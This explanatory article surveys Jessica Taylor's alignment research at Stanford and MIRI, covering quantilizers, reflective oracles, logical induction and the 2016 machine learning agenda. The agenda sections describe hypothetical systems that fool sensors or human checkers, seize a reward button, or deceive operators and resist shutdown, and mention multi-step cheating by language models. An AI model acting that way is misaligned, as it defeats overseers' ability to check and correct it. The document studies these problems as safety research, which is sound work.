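# Jessica Taylor: career and main works, from Stanford and MIRI to independent writing

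## From Stanford to MIRI

Jessica Taylor is a researcher and writer on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their operators, or humanity at large, want. From 2015 to 2017 Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did mathematical research on making advanced AI safe. Most of Taylor's writing since then has appeared on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, and on a blog called Unstable Ontology. Some readers know Taylor for the mathematical papers of the MIRI years. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which counted one of the authors among its associates, said in its review of 2016 that one of these papers resolved a longstanding open problem in game theory. Other readers know Taylor as a former insider who came to disagree publicly with MIRI about how soon human-level AI would arrive and how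 openly researchers should talk about it.

Taylor co-wrote a machine learning paper at Stanford in 2013 and joined MIRI on 1 August 2015. By the autumn of 2016 Taylor had written or co-written papers on quantilizers (agents that pick at random among good actions instead of always taking the best one), reflective oracles (hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device) and logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them). In 2016 Taylor also led a new MIRI agenda on machine learning. MIRI announced Taylor's departure in its *July 2017 Newsletter*. Taylor later did forecasting work with a research group called Median Group and wrote essays on AI, mathematics and philosophy, which Taylor was still publishing in 2025.

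### Stanford

Taylor earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford. According to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015), a post introducing the institute's new researchers, the master's covered machine learning and probabilistic programming. In probabilistic programming, a programmer models an uncertain process as a program that makes random choices, and software then works out which choices probably led to an observed result.

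As an undergraduate, Taylor did research at Stanford's Computation and Cognition Lab (CoCoLab), which studies "the computational basis of natural and artificial intelligence". Its research concerns people at least as much as machines, and covers how words connect to the world, how people reason about other minds, and how concepts form. The lab also develops general tools for machine learning, including probabilistic programming.

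While at Stanford, Taylor co-wrote *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013), which starts from a puzzle about perception. People recognise a word or an object in a few hundred milliseconds. Bayesian inference, which works back from observations to their probable causes, often describes perception best, but it takes a great deal of computing. The paper proposes doing much of that computing in advance and reusing it.

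Their example is the brightness of a surface. The light falling on the surface and the surface's reflectance together determine its luminance, and the luminance, plus some noise, determines what an observer sees. With x for the hidden causes and y for the observations, a model of this kind multiplies together the probability of each variable given the variables that directly produce it (its "parents"):

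p(x, y) = ∏ p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) · ∏ p(yⱼ | parents of yⱼ)

The same distribution also has a reversed form, in which the observations come first and each hidden cause depends on what precedes it in the reversed order:

p(x, y) = p(y) · ∏ p(xᵢ | reversed parents of xᵢ)

Anyone who has the reversed probabilities can start from the observation and sample backwards to a likely explanation, but the probabilities are hard to get. The simplest method in the paper estimates them by counting how often each outcome occurs in a set of samples. The paper proves that these estimates converge on the right values as the number of samples grows, even when the samples come from earlier problems with different observations. Until then the estimates are biased, so the method uses them only to make suggestions. A standard procedure, Metropolis-Hastings, then accepts or rejects each suggestion so that the accepted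 ones follow the correct distribution in the long run. On a test network of 120 variables, after training on ten earlier problems, the method approached the answer to a new problem faster than a sampler that revises one variable at a time. With little training it did worse, because the procedure rejected most of the large jumps.

### Google, a PhD or MIRI

After the master's, Taylor had job offers from Google, for machine learning research, and from MIRI, for alignment research, and had also considered a PhD at Stanford or Berkeley. Taylor explained the decision years later in the essay *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a Berkeley nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops and shared people and programmes with MIRI). Taylor first ruled out the PhD, thinking that research in industry offered a better chance of working on problems that matter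 to the world. MIRI paid less than Google, but Taylor thought alignment was probably much more important than anything on offer at Google, and liked the prospect of working with smart, ambitious colleagues.

Those colleagues had a body of writing in common, the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, minds and AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates both the essays and the start of LessWrong to between 2006 and 2009. Taylor had reached several of the essays' ideas independently. One was functionalism, the view that something is a thought or a pain because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. Another was that Solomonoff induction, a rule for learning from data that favours explanations a short program can express, describes mathematically what it is to learn from experience.

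The third was a view on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor sets out an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to take that box alone. "One-boxers" take just the closed box, because people who do so nearly always leave with the million, while "two-boxers" take both, because their choice can't change what the boxes already hold. Taylor, like Yudkowsky, thinks one-boxing is more rational. Many philosophers disagree, so a workplace that took this answer seriously obviously appealed to someone who had reached it independently.

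Taylor also knew in 2015 that MIRI's outlook was far from the mainstream, and that it gave a small set of people, many of them in the same circle, an outsized part in the world's future. This did not seem a strong objection to Taylor, who was willing to accept that a rare kind of research would matter a great deal if the most reasonable ideas implied it, since that has happened before in history. The essay is mostly critical of MIRI, which makes these warm passages more credible. It still describes reflective oracles and logical induction as among the best research of Taylor's career.

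Nor was it a leap into the unknown. MIRI mentioned in August 2015 that Taylor had been working with the institute in spare time for many months. One result was a paper with the MIRI researchers Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, "Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI", which a conference on artificial general intelligence accepted before Taylor's first day on the staff. (AIXI is an idealised agent that predicts the world by Solomonoff induction and then picks the actions with the best expected reward.)

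### MIRI in 2015 and agent foundations

The institute Taylor joined had formerly been called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had run annual public conferences. It sold the conferences after the 2012 event, took its present name, and in 2013 announced a shift from outreach to research. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, described it as a nonprofit working on "technical obstacles to designing beneficial smarter-than-human artificial intelligence". Soares, a former Google engineer, had become executive director in June 2015.

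It was also tiny. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), a July appeal to donors, describes a "three-person research team": Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had arrived only in March. Taylor became the fourth member. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and a co-founder of CFAR, became the fifth research fellow in September, and Scott Garrabrant, who had been finishing a mathematics doctorate, followed in December. In the appeal, MIRI said it could grow to roughly ten researchers if donors gave $500,000. They gave $631,957, but one of the planned recruits put off his start, and MIRI ended the year with about six. In a group that small, a recent graduate could lead a research agenda within a year, as Taylor did.

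In 2015 the group had one main agenda, agent foundations. MIRI's *Our Team* page names Soares as the main author of the overview document, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" (2014). The agenda covers the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making, including what the textbook model of a rational agent leaves out. In that model, an agent maximises expected utility, which means it lists its possible actions, works out the average score each would earn on its goal, and takes the action with the highest average. The model assumes that the agent stands outside the world it is thinking about and has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. But an actual AI system is a program running on a computer inside the world, with limited time.

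The program then faces several problems. It has to act before it has finished its calculations, so it needs probabilities for mathematical facts, such as the trillionth digit of pi, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about those. It may have to predict other agents that are predicting it, or decide whether to trust a successor smarter than itself. It also has to compare actions. If the program is deterministic, it will take exactly one of them, so asking what would happen if it took another means reasoning from a logically impossible premise. Soares and Fallenstein worked on this last problem in a 2015 paper on what they called counterpossibles. Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty. If the player is a program, the predictor can predict its choice by running a copy of it, so it is no longer obvious that the player's choice and the contents of the box are independent.

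Researchers on the agenda usually set aside limits on computing power and asked how one would solve such a problem in principle. MIRI justified this approach by arguing that people will struggle to align a system without a correct theory of what its reasoning is supposed to accomplish. Other alignment researchers doubted that such a theory was needed, or that it would help much in understanding the systems companies would actually build. Taylor's later machine learning agenda arose partly from the second doubt.

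### Learning preferences from irrational people

Taylor was also named as a collaborator on a project much closer to the Stanford work. In mid-2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, used money from Elon Musk to fund AI safety research by 37 teams. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* posts report that $227,212 of it went to Owain Evans, at the Future of Humanity Institute, "in collaboration with Jessica Taylor". MIRI received $250,000 from the same programme for its own agenda.

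The aim was to develop algorithms that learn what people want from what they do. Existing methods, known as inverse reinforcement learning, used a model of how an agent with given goals would act to infer goals from actions. But they assumed that people choose the best action apart from random errors, when human errors are systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, such an algorithm will infer that they value smoking.

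*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), the main paper to come out of the grant, built the errors into the model. Two of its three authors had been Taylor's co-authors in 2013. The model included false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a well-studied bias in which the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is. If k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are moved 30 days into the future, their values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but switches to the $100 when the day comes.

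The authors then described a possible person by a bundle of unknowns θ: what the person likes and believes, how strongly the person discounts the future, whether the person foresees that weakness, and how much plain randomness there is in the choices. Bayes' theorem does the rest:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

In one of their examples, Alice walks through a small grid of streets by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. No consistent preference explains this well, since a committed donut lover would have gone to another branch nearer the start. Her behavior makes sense if she discounts the future and fails to foresee temptation. She would then value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to walk past them. In another example, someone eats donuts two times out of three. Under a model without this bias, the person prefers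 donuts, but a model that includes it gives a 0.59 probability that they prefer the cafe.

That is not far above a coin toss, although the figure rises if one assumes less randomness. The researchers also asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's, and the explanations they rated highest involved yielding to temptation or avoiding it. This is good evidence that the program interprets simple behaviour much as people do, but weaker evidence that either interprets it correctly. The researchers had also chosen by hand which biases the program could consider.

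In *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a progress report for the funder, Kumar (2016) lists a second paper and an online textbook, agentmodels.org. The paper added short-sighted planners and showed that algorithms assuming perfect rationality can go wrong by any amount. By 2018 Evans was cautious about how far the approach could go. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Davey (2018) reports his example of someone who has promised to clean the house when a friend invites them to a party. If they go, they may be biased or they may value living for the moment, and their behaviour alone may not show which. Evans counted "realizing that this is very difficult, and understanding why" as one of the project's results.

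Research published in 2026 supports Evans. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still learning how to get what they want. They found guarantees for some methods of inferring these people's goals and proved that other methods can have none. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) concludes that a biased user of an AI system in one setting can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another setting with rescaled rewards, so an observer cannot tell them apart without intervening.

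Taylor's share of the project is hard to determine, but she probably did little after the application. Kumar credits even a research assistant and a software engineer but doesn't mention Taylor, and Evans's curriculum vitae (2020) lists the grant as held with Andreas Stuhlmüller. Taylor worked mainly on theory in her first year at MIRI. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists a paper she wrote with Garrabrant and Soares on learning from feedback that arrives after unbounded delays, and one with Fallenstein and Jan Leike on the "grain of truth" problem, the game theory result that the Future of Humanity Institute singled out.

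## The theoretical papers of 2015 and 2016

### Quantilizers

An expected utility maximiser takes whatever action scores highest on its goal, which causes trouble if the people who wrote the goal left something out. In the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, Taylor gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If its goal doesn't count a market crash as bad and a crash would be profitable, the system may well cause one.

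A more thorough search makes this worse. Suppose a goal is accurate for ordinary plans but badly wrong about a few strange ones. A person choosing plans in the usual way will rarely come across those few. A maximiser compares every plan, and a harmful shortcut can easily score highest because the score includes its benefits but not its harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it.

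Taylor's alternative appears in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", a solo paper from AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Besides a goal, a quantilizer needs a base distribution, γ, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. It also needs a number q, above 0 and no greater than 1. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, then works down from the top, adding up their probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, only part of its probability counts. The quantilizer then picks at random among the counted actions, in proportion to the probability counted for each. With q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q approaches 0 it turns into a maximiser.

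This procedure never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Now let c(a) be the cost of action a that the goal leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. If P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then:

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, so Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a)

In words, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent just followed γ.

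Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them has a hidden cost of 1,000 while the others have none. Following γ has an expected cost of 1. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 best-scoring plans. If the bad plan is among them, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, so the expected cost is 10, which is the limit. If it isn't, the cost is zero. A maximiser incurs the full cost of 1,000 whenever the bad plan has the highest score.

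Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score while guaranteeing the same limit. If a method gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, harm caused only by that action would break the limit. The best an agent can do is therefore to give each action this maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

Quantilization is related to satisficing, in which an agent accepts any action that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that the agent could build a maximiser to do the job, since that would probably be good enough too. MIRI argued that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution γ.

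The guarantee depends heavily on γ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked any particular apple. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. If γ describes people who often do serious damage, a limit of ten times their average damage offers little protection. Taylor also noticed a subtler problem. Ordinary actions may have enormous good and bad long-run effects that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could keep most of the expected harm, or multiply it, without keeping the benefit that balanced it.

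The bound also weakens as the quantilizer becomes more capable. If human experts would come up with a brilliant plan one time in a million, q must be about one millionth for the quantilizer to choose that plan reliably. The bound on expected harm is then a million times the ordinary level.

Repeated choices also weaken a quantilizer's safety guarantee. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of n steps, some sequences of actions can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as they were under the base distribution γ. With q = 1/8, two steps can produce a factor of 64. Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, where γ gives each option a 50% chance. Each trade is ordinary, but if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the file as software, a million of them could encode a dangerous program. Treating the whole sequence as one choice restores the factor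 of 1/q, but the agent then has to rank entire sequences in advance.

Later researchers have used quantilizers more as an idea than as a design. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), whose acknowledgments mention Taylor's comments, adapted them to agents whose reward signal can be wrong. The paper left open how such an agent might adjust its threshold as it learns. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than something that could be built in practice.

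*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more sceptical. It cites a 2016 paper by Taylor and colleagues for the general idea of making agents optimise less strongly, but doubts that the benefit would justify restricting all of an agent's planning and execution. It is more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system is trained to plan, which has prevented some multi-step cheating in experiments with language models. The objection to weaker optimisation is a strong one against quantilizers, since a small q gives a weak guarantee and a large q gives little improvement on γ.

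### Reflective oracles

A quantilizer still has to predict what each action would lead to, which is especially hard when other agents are trying to predict the quantilizer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

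Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other's code to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. A cleverer method of prediction wouldn't help either. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails. But then the first foresees that and chooses tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to choose heads.

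Game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and in the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. But the theory specifies the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano objected that players are physical objects, no more special than "rocks or clouds". They wanted an agent to be able to treat its opponent as an ordinary part of its surroundings.

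Their solution is the reflective oracle. A program asks it whether some program M, which may itself consult the oracle, returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle obeys these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule prevents contradictions. A program might query the oracle about whether it will itself return 1 with a probability above one half, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always return 0, a contradiction. A probability below one half fails in the same way. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, where the oracle may randomise. If it answers 1 half the time, the program also returns 1 half the time, as required.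 A fixed-point theorem shows that some oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half. It is exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer randomly, which does no harm.

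In matching pennies, heads counts as 1 and the second player chooses it with probability s. Heads is worth s to the first player and tails is worth 1 − s, so the formula gives s. If s is above one half, the oracle's answers make the first player always choose heads. The second player's best choice is then tails, which makes s 0, a contradiction. If s is below one half, the first player always chooses tails, so the second player's best choice is heads, which makes s 1, another contradiction. So s must be one half, and by the same reasoning the first player also chooses heads with probability one half. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

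The paper proves that, in games generally, agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. When a game has several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, the oracle that all the players share already determines which one they play, so the theory doesn't explain how separate agents would come to coordinate.

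### The grain of truth problem

People who play the same game repeatedly can learn about each other. In 1993 the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually come very close to a Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold. Each player must choose the best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", which is some probability, however small, given to what the others are actually doing.

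Satisfying both conditions at once is hard. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain why in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on, the best response is a strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. This is typical, because working out the best response to a set of strategies usually takes more computing power than any strategy in the set has.

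Reflective oracles avoid this problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein considered the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of such an oracle. A program of the same kind can represent a player's uncertainty about all these strategies and find the best action just by asking the oracle further questions. The best response is therefore also in the set, which includes every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow.

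The paper also shows that a computer can approximate the oracle. At stage k, an algorithm proposes rough answers to the first k questions, runs the relevant programs for k steps to check for inconsistencies, and backtracks if it reaches a dead end. Its answers converge on those of a true reflective oracle, but nobody can tell at any stage how close they are, so the method has little practical use.

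Even with a grain of truth, players who don't know what game they are in may never learn to play well. In another example from the paper, two players play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. The second player could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern, but never tries because it is convinced that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agent explore, and the probability that each player is within any chosen margin of its best response then approaches 1.

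Taylor returned to the problem nine years later in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), written with Wyeth, Hutter and Leike. The paper acknowledges that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, who had called their earlier result a solution to the full problem, did not correctly state or fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, while Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and always choose their best response. The new paper supplies the missing proof and describes an agent that can hold consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

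### Logical induction

The agents in these papers can ask an oracle about the results of a calculation. A real reasoner has no oracle, and needs probabilities for mathematical facts that it hasn't worked out yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi to show why ordinary probability theory can't supply these probabilities. If that digit is a 7, this is a mathematical fact, so it follows logically from any other, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

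The paper, whose other authors were Critch, Soares and Taylor, replaces this demand with a weaker one, defined using an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and each price is the probability it assigns to that statement, so 75 cents means 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction reveals new theorems. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

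Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader can lose only what it has spent on shares. After that, each 50-cent share immediately pays $1, so the trader's profits grow without limit. More generally, a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every outcome that the theorems published so far leave open. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

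A trader can profit from shares in two statements even if neither is ever settled. Suppose mathematicians can prove that at least one of them is true, but not which. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents spends $5. Once the proof appears, the shares are together worth at least $10. If the reasoner kept offering those prices, it would lose without limit, so it has to learn how statements are related as well as which ones are true.

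This criterion produces several kinds of sensible behaviour. If the reasoner kept charging 30 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at large values of n, a trader could sell those shares and pay out on only about a tenth of them. So if no faster method can predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents. Similarly, a logical inductor learns to give high probabilities to theorems that fit a recognisable pattern, often long before anyone proves them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

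Self-reference causes trouble here too, as with a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would buy at any lower price and sell at 50 cents or more, so no price seems stable. The paper requires traders to adjust their orders continuously as prices change, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Reflective oracles similarly use random answers at the threshold to replace an abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a range of values in between.

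The proof that logical inductors exist constructs one, using an algorithm that goes through the possible traders, combines more of them each day into a single "supertrader", and finds prices at which that supertrader can't profit. A computer could run this in principle, but it would be extremely inefficient. The guarantees mostly concern what happens eventually, with only loose limits on how long that takes, and the algorithm has no method for prioritizing questions. The authors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter version by the same five authors.

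The central idea was Garrabrant's. In an online question session held by MIRI (2016), Soares credited him with developing logical induction, and a colleague added that the idea had come to him on his walk to work. The co-authors' individual contributions are less clear, but Taylor had worked on the problem before. The 2016 paper cites an earlier one by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor as an attempt to state formally how a reasoner should learn statistical patterns such as the one in the digits of pi.

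### Reception

Years later, replying to Taylor's critical essay about MIRI, Soares called Taylor's contributions valuable and described quantilizers and reflective Solomonoff induction as "some cool stuff". Soares was disputing parts of the essay at the time, which probably makes the praise more credible than it would be in a fundraising post.

Outsiders disagreed about the value of MIRI's research. At the 2016 session, Rob Bensinger of MIRI listed evidence that a layman might use to judge it. In its favour, a leading AI conference had accepted the work on reflective oracles, and Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, thought logical induction important and theoretically interesting. Bensinger also reported that reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, were unimpressed by a set of early results leading up to logical induction, and that its research advisers doubted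 that work on logical uncertainty or decision theory was likely to matter for safety. One outside reviewer did call a different MIRI result "an important milestone". Bensinger's summary is probably fair, since MIRI had little reason to exaggerate the criticism, but the reviewers' judgement of the mathematics was based on preliminary results, not the finished paper.

The doubt about relevance is harder to answer. Soares said in the same session that logical induction was serious progress on two or perhaps three of the big open problems he had named a year earlier, but also that it "isn't that big a result" and that nobody could use it directly to align an AI system. He saw it as a step towards understanding good reasoning, which he expected to be useful later. One point in dispute was whether that understanding was necessary. Paul Christiano, who was Taylor's co-author on reflective oracles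 and one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, disagreed with Soares about how hard it would be to align AI systems without a correct theory of how they reason.

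## The machine learning agenda, leaving MIRI and the later criticism

MIRI intended its agent foundations research to be useful whatever form advanced AI took. By March 2016, with neural networks improving quickly, Taylor thought that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning in particular. Conversations with Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano produced a list of problems. In an announcement for MIRI, Taylor wrote that the underlying question was what to do if techniques much like those of current machine learning create AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, who made up half of MIRI's team, planned to spend most of their time on the new agenda for at least a year.

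*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI's written version of a talk Taylor gave in 2016, lists three assumptions behind the work: that advanced AI will probably look like a more powerful version of today's machine learning, that AGI will probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that building "task-directed" AI is a good idea. A task-directed system has a fairly concrete job, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, and people help it by clarifying the job and checking its plans. A more ambitious system would work out what humans value and act on that. Taylor hoped that task-directed AI would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, so that people could then work on the ambitious kind with less time pressure.

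Taylor thought the three assumptions deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives, though she wasn't confident that all three were true. In a discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case*, a respondent called the scenario relatively pessimistic because it leaves little time for alignment research and involves systems not much more principled than modern deep learning.

### The eight problems

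Later in 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the agenda in full. It is usually known as AAMLS, after the paper's initials, and has eight problems:

- **Inductive ambiguity identification:** noticing when the training examples don't settle how to classify a new case, and asking a person.
- **Robust human imitation:** doing what a person would do, even on a complex task.
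- **Informed oversight:** helping an overseer judge the system's work, for instance by reporting which books a story copies from.
- **Generalizable environmental goals:** pursuing a result in the world and not just a sensor reading.
- **Conservative concepts:** avoiding odd edge cases, such as tiny burritos that are cheap to make.
- **Impact measures:** limiting side effects, such as tearing down nearby houses for building materials.
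- **Mild optimization:** stopping when the result is good enough, which was also the aim of quantilizers.
- **Averting instrumental incentives:** removing a system's reasons to deceive its operators, gather resources or resist being shut down.

The first three problems are about keeping people involved in a system's decisions to make it safer. The rest concern systems that people can't supervise so closely. MIRI's announcement of the paper illustrated the difference with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity notices it isn't sure whether cats are food and asks, while one with conservative concepts assumes they aren't, because wrongly ruling out a food does less harm than wrongly including one.

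Another agenda from 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, covered some of the same topics. It focused on problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Taylor and colleagues spent more time on problems with little existing research, and wanted solutions that would still work in systems far more capable than any of that time. They also wanted very strong guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

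### Tanks and strawberries

The standard illustration of ambiguity identification is a story about an army that trains a neural network to recognise tanks. All the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days. The network classifies these photographs very well, but it has learned to recognise clouds. The photographs don't show which distinction the trainers intended. Taylor wanted a classifier that would detect this ambiguity when shown a tank in sunshine and request clarification from its trainers.

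One existing approach, called "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, treats the task as a game. In each round the system receives an example with a true answer y, such as the probability that a person would label a picture a tank. The system either outputs an estimate, ŷ, or outputs "I don't know" and then receives a label. It loses if ŷ differs from y by more than a small number ε. The aim is never to lose, while outputting "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

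The system keeps every rule that has fitted the examples so far and answers only when the rules all give the same answer. "Tanks" and "clouds" give the same answer for every training photograph but different answers for a tank in sunshine, so the system asks for the correct answer, which eliminates one of the rules. In the simplest case, with N possible rules and definite yes-or-no answers, every question eliminates at least one rule, so the system never needs more than N − 1 questions.

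The method works only if one of the rules is correct. If an enemy starts to disguise its tanks and none of the rules accounts for disguises, they may all agree that a disguised tank isn't a tank. The system then gives a wrong answer without asking. Also, efficient KWIK methods exist only for kinds of rules far simpler than what a neural network learns.

Taylor tried to weaken the assumption. Suppose the system starts with a probability distribution Q over the rules that might connect pictures to labels, and that a better distribution P exists but is unknown. Taylor assumed that, for some number k and every rule f:

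Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

If k = 10, a rule that has a 50% probability under P must have at least 5% under Q. Q can therefore be badly wrong about how likely the rules are, but it can't give a negligible probability to a rule that is fairly likely under P. This is another use of the "grain of truth" idea from game theory. The system was meant to do almost as well as if it had started with P. Early results suggested that this was possible in some settings without catastrophic mistakes, but Taylor later thought the line of research was probably a dead end.

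Environmental goals present a different difficulty, which MIRI's announcement illustrates with a system whose goal is to have a strawberry in the room. If its reward depends on what its sensors detect, it gets the same reward for tricking the sensors as for fetching a strawberry. In the paper's version, researchers train a system to provide food and check its results with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button on seeing food. A fake sandwich with the right weight and appearance would satisfy all three. In her talk, Taylor adds that a sufficiently capable system would have an incentive to take the button away and press it itself.

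Better sensors make cheating harder, but a more capable system may learn to fool them too. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that had no incentive to fool every sensor at once, even if it could. The training examples are ambiguous here too, since they fit both "put food in the room" and "make the sensors report food". Asking a person helps less than it did with the tanks, because the system can fool the person too.

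### Why the agenda stalled

Progress was slow. Apart from the work on ambiguity, which Taylor did with help from researcher Ryan Carey, the group reached a slightly better but still vague understanding of some of the problems.

Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard, and attributed this to how they had been chosen. Taylor had included problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong sense that anyone could solve them. The argument for each was roughly that an existing method had a flaw and that something better ought to exist, perhaps because people can do the task. With logical uncertainty, by contrast, researchers could suspect before anyone invented logical induction that some method would work as the available time grew without limit, and could look for it.

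There was also no clear standard for a solution. Taylor prefers theory to experiment, and a theorist needs to know what a proof should prove. For environmental goals, it wasn't clear that the problem had a recognisable mathematical statement. Taylor came to suspect that philosophical confusion lay behind the mathematical problem. If people don't understand what it means for a system to care about a strawberry rather than an image of it, writing their current ideas in symbols won't help. Taylor found it hard to imagine the premises or conclusion of a proof that would settle such a question.

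The agenda was also more ambitious than agent foundations in that it was meant to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify a goal, for anyone with powerful machine learning. It therefore faced difficulties that narrower research could avoid.

Finally, Taylor mostly did other things while officially leading the work. Around September 2016 Taylor worked on logical induction, in November and December on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about alignment, and later on strategy and how groups form beliefs. Taylor thought this was mostly the right choice, because the other work was probably more valuable, but admitted that it had made the official story somewhat misleading. The problems may well be as hard as Taylor thought, but the agenda's failure is only weak evidence of that, because a small group worked on them part-time.

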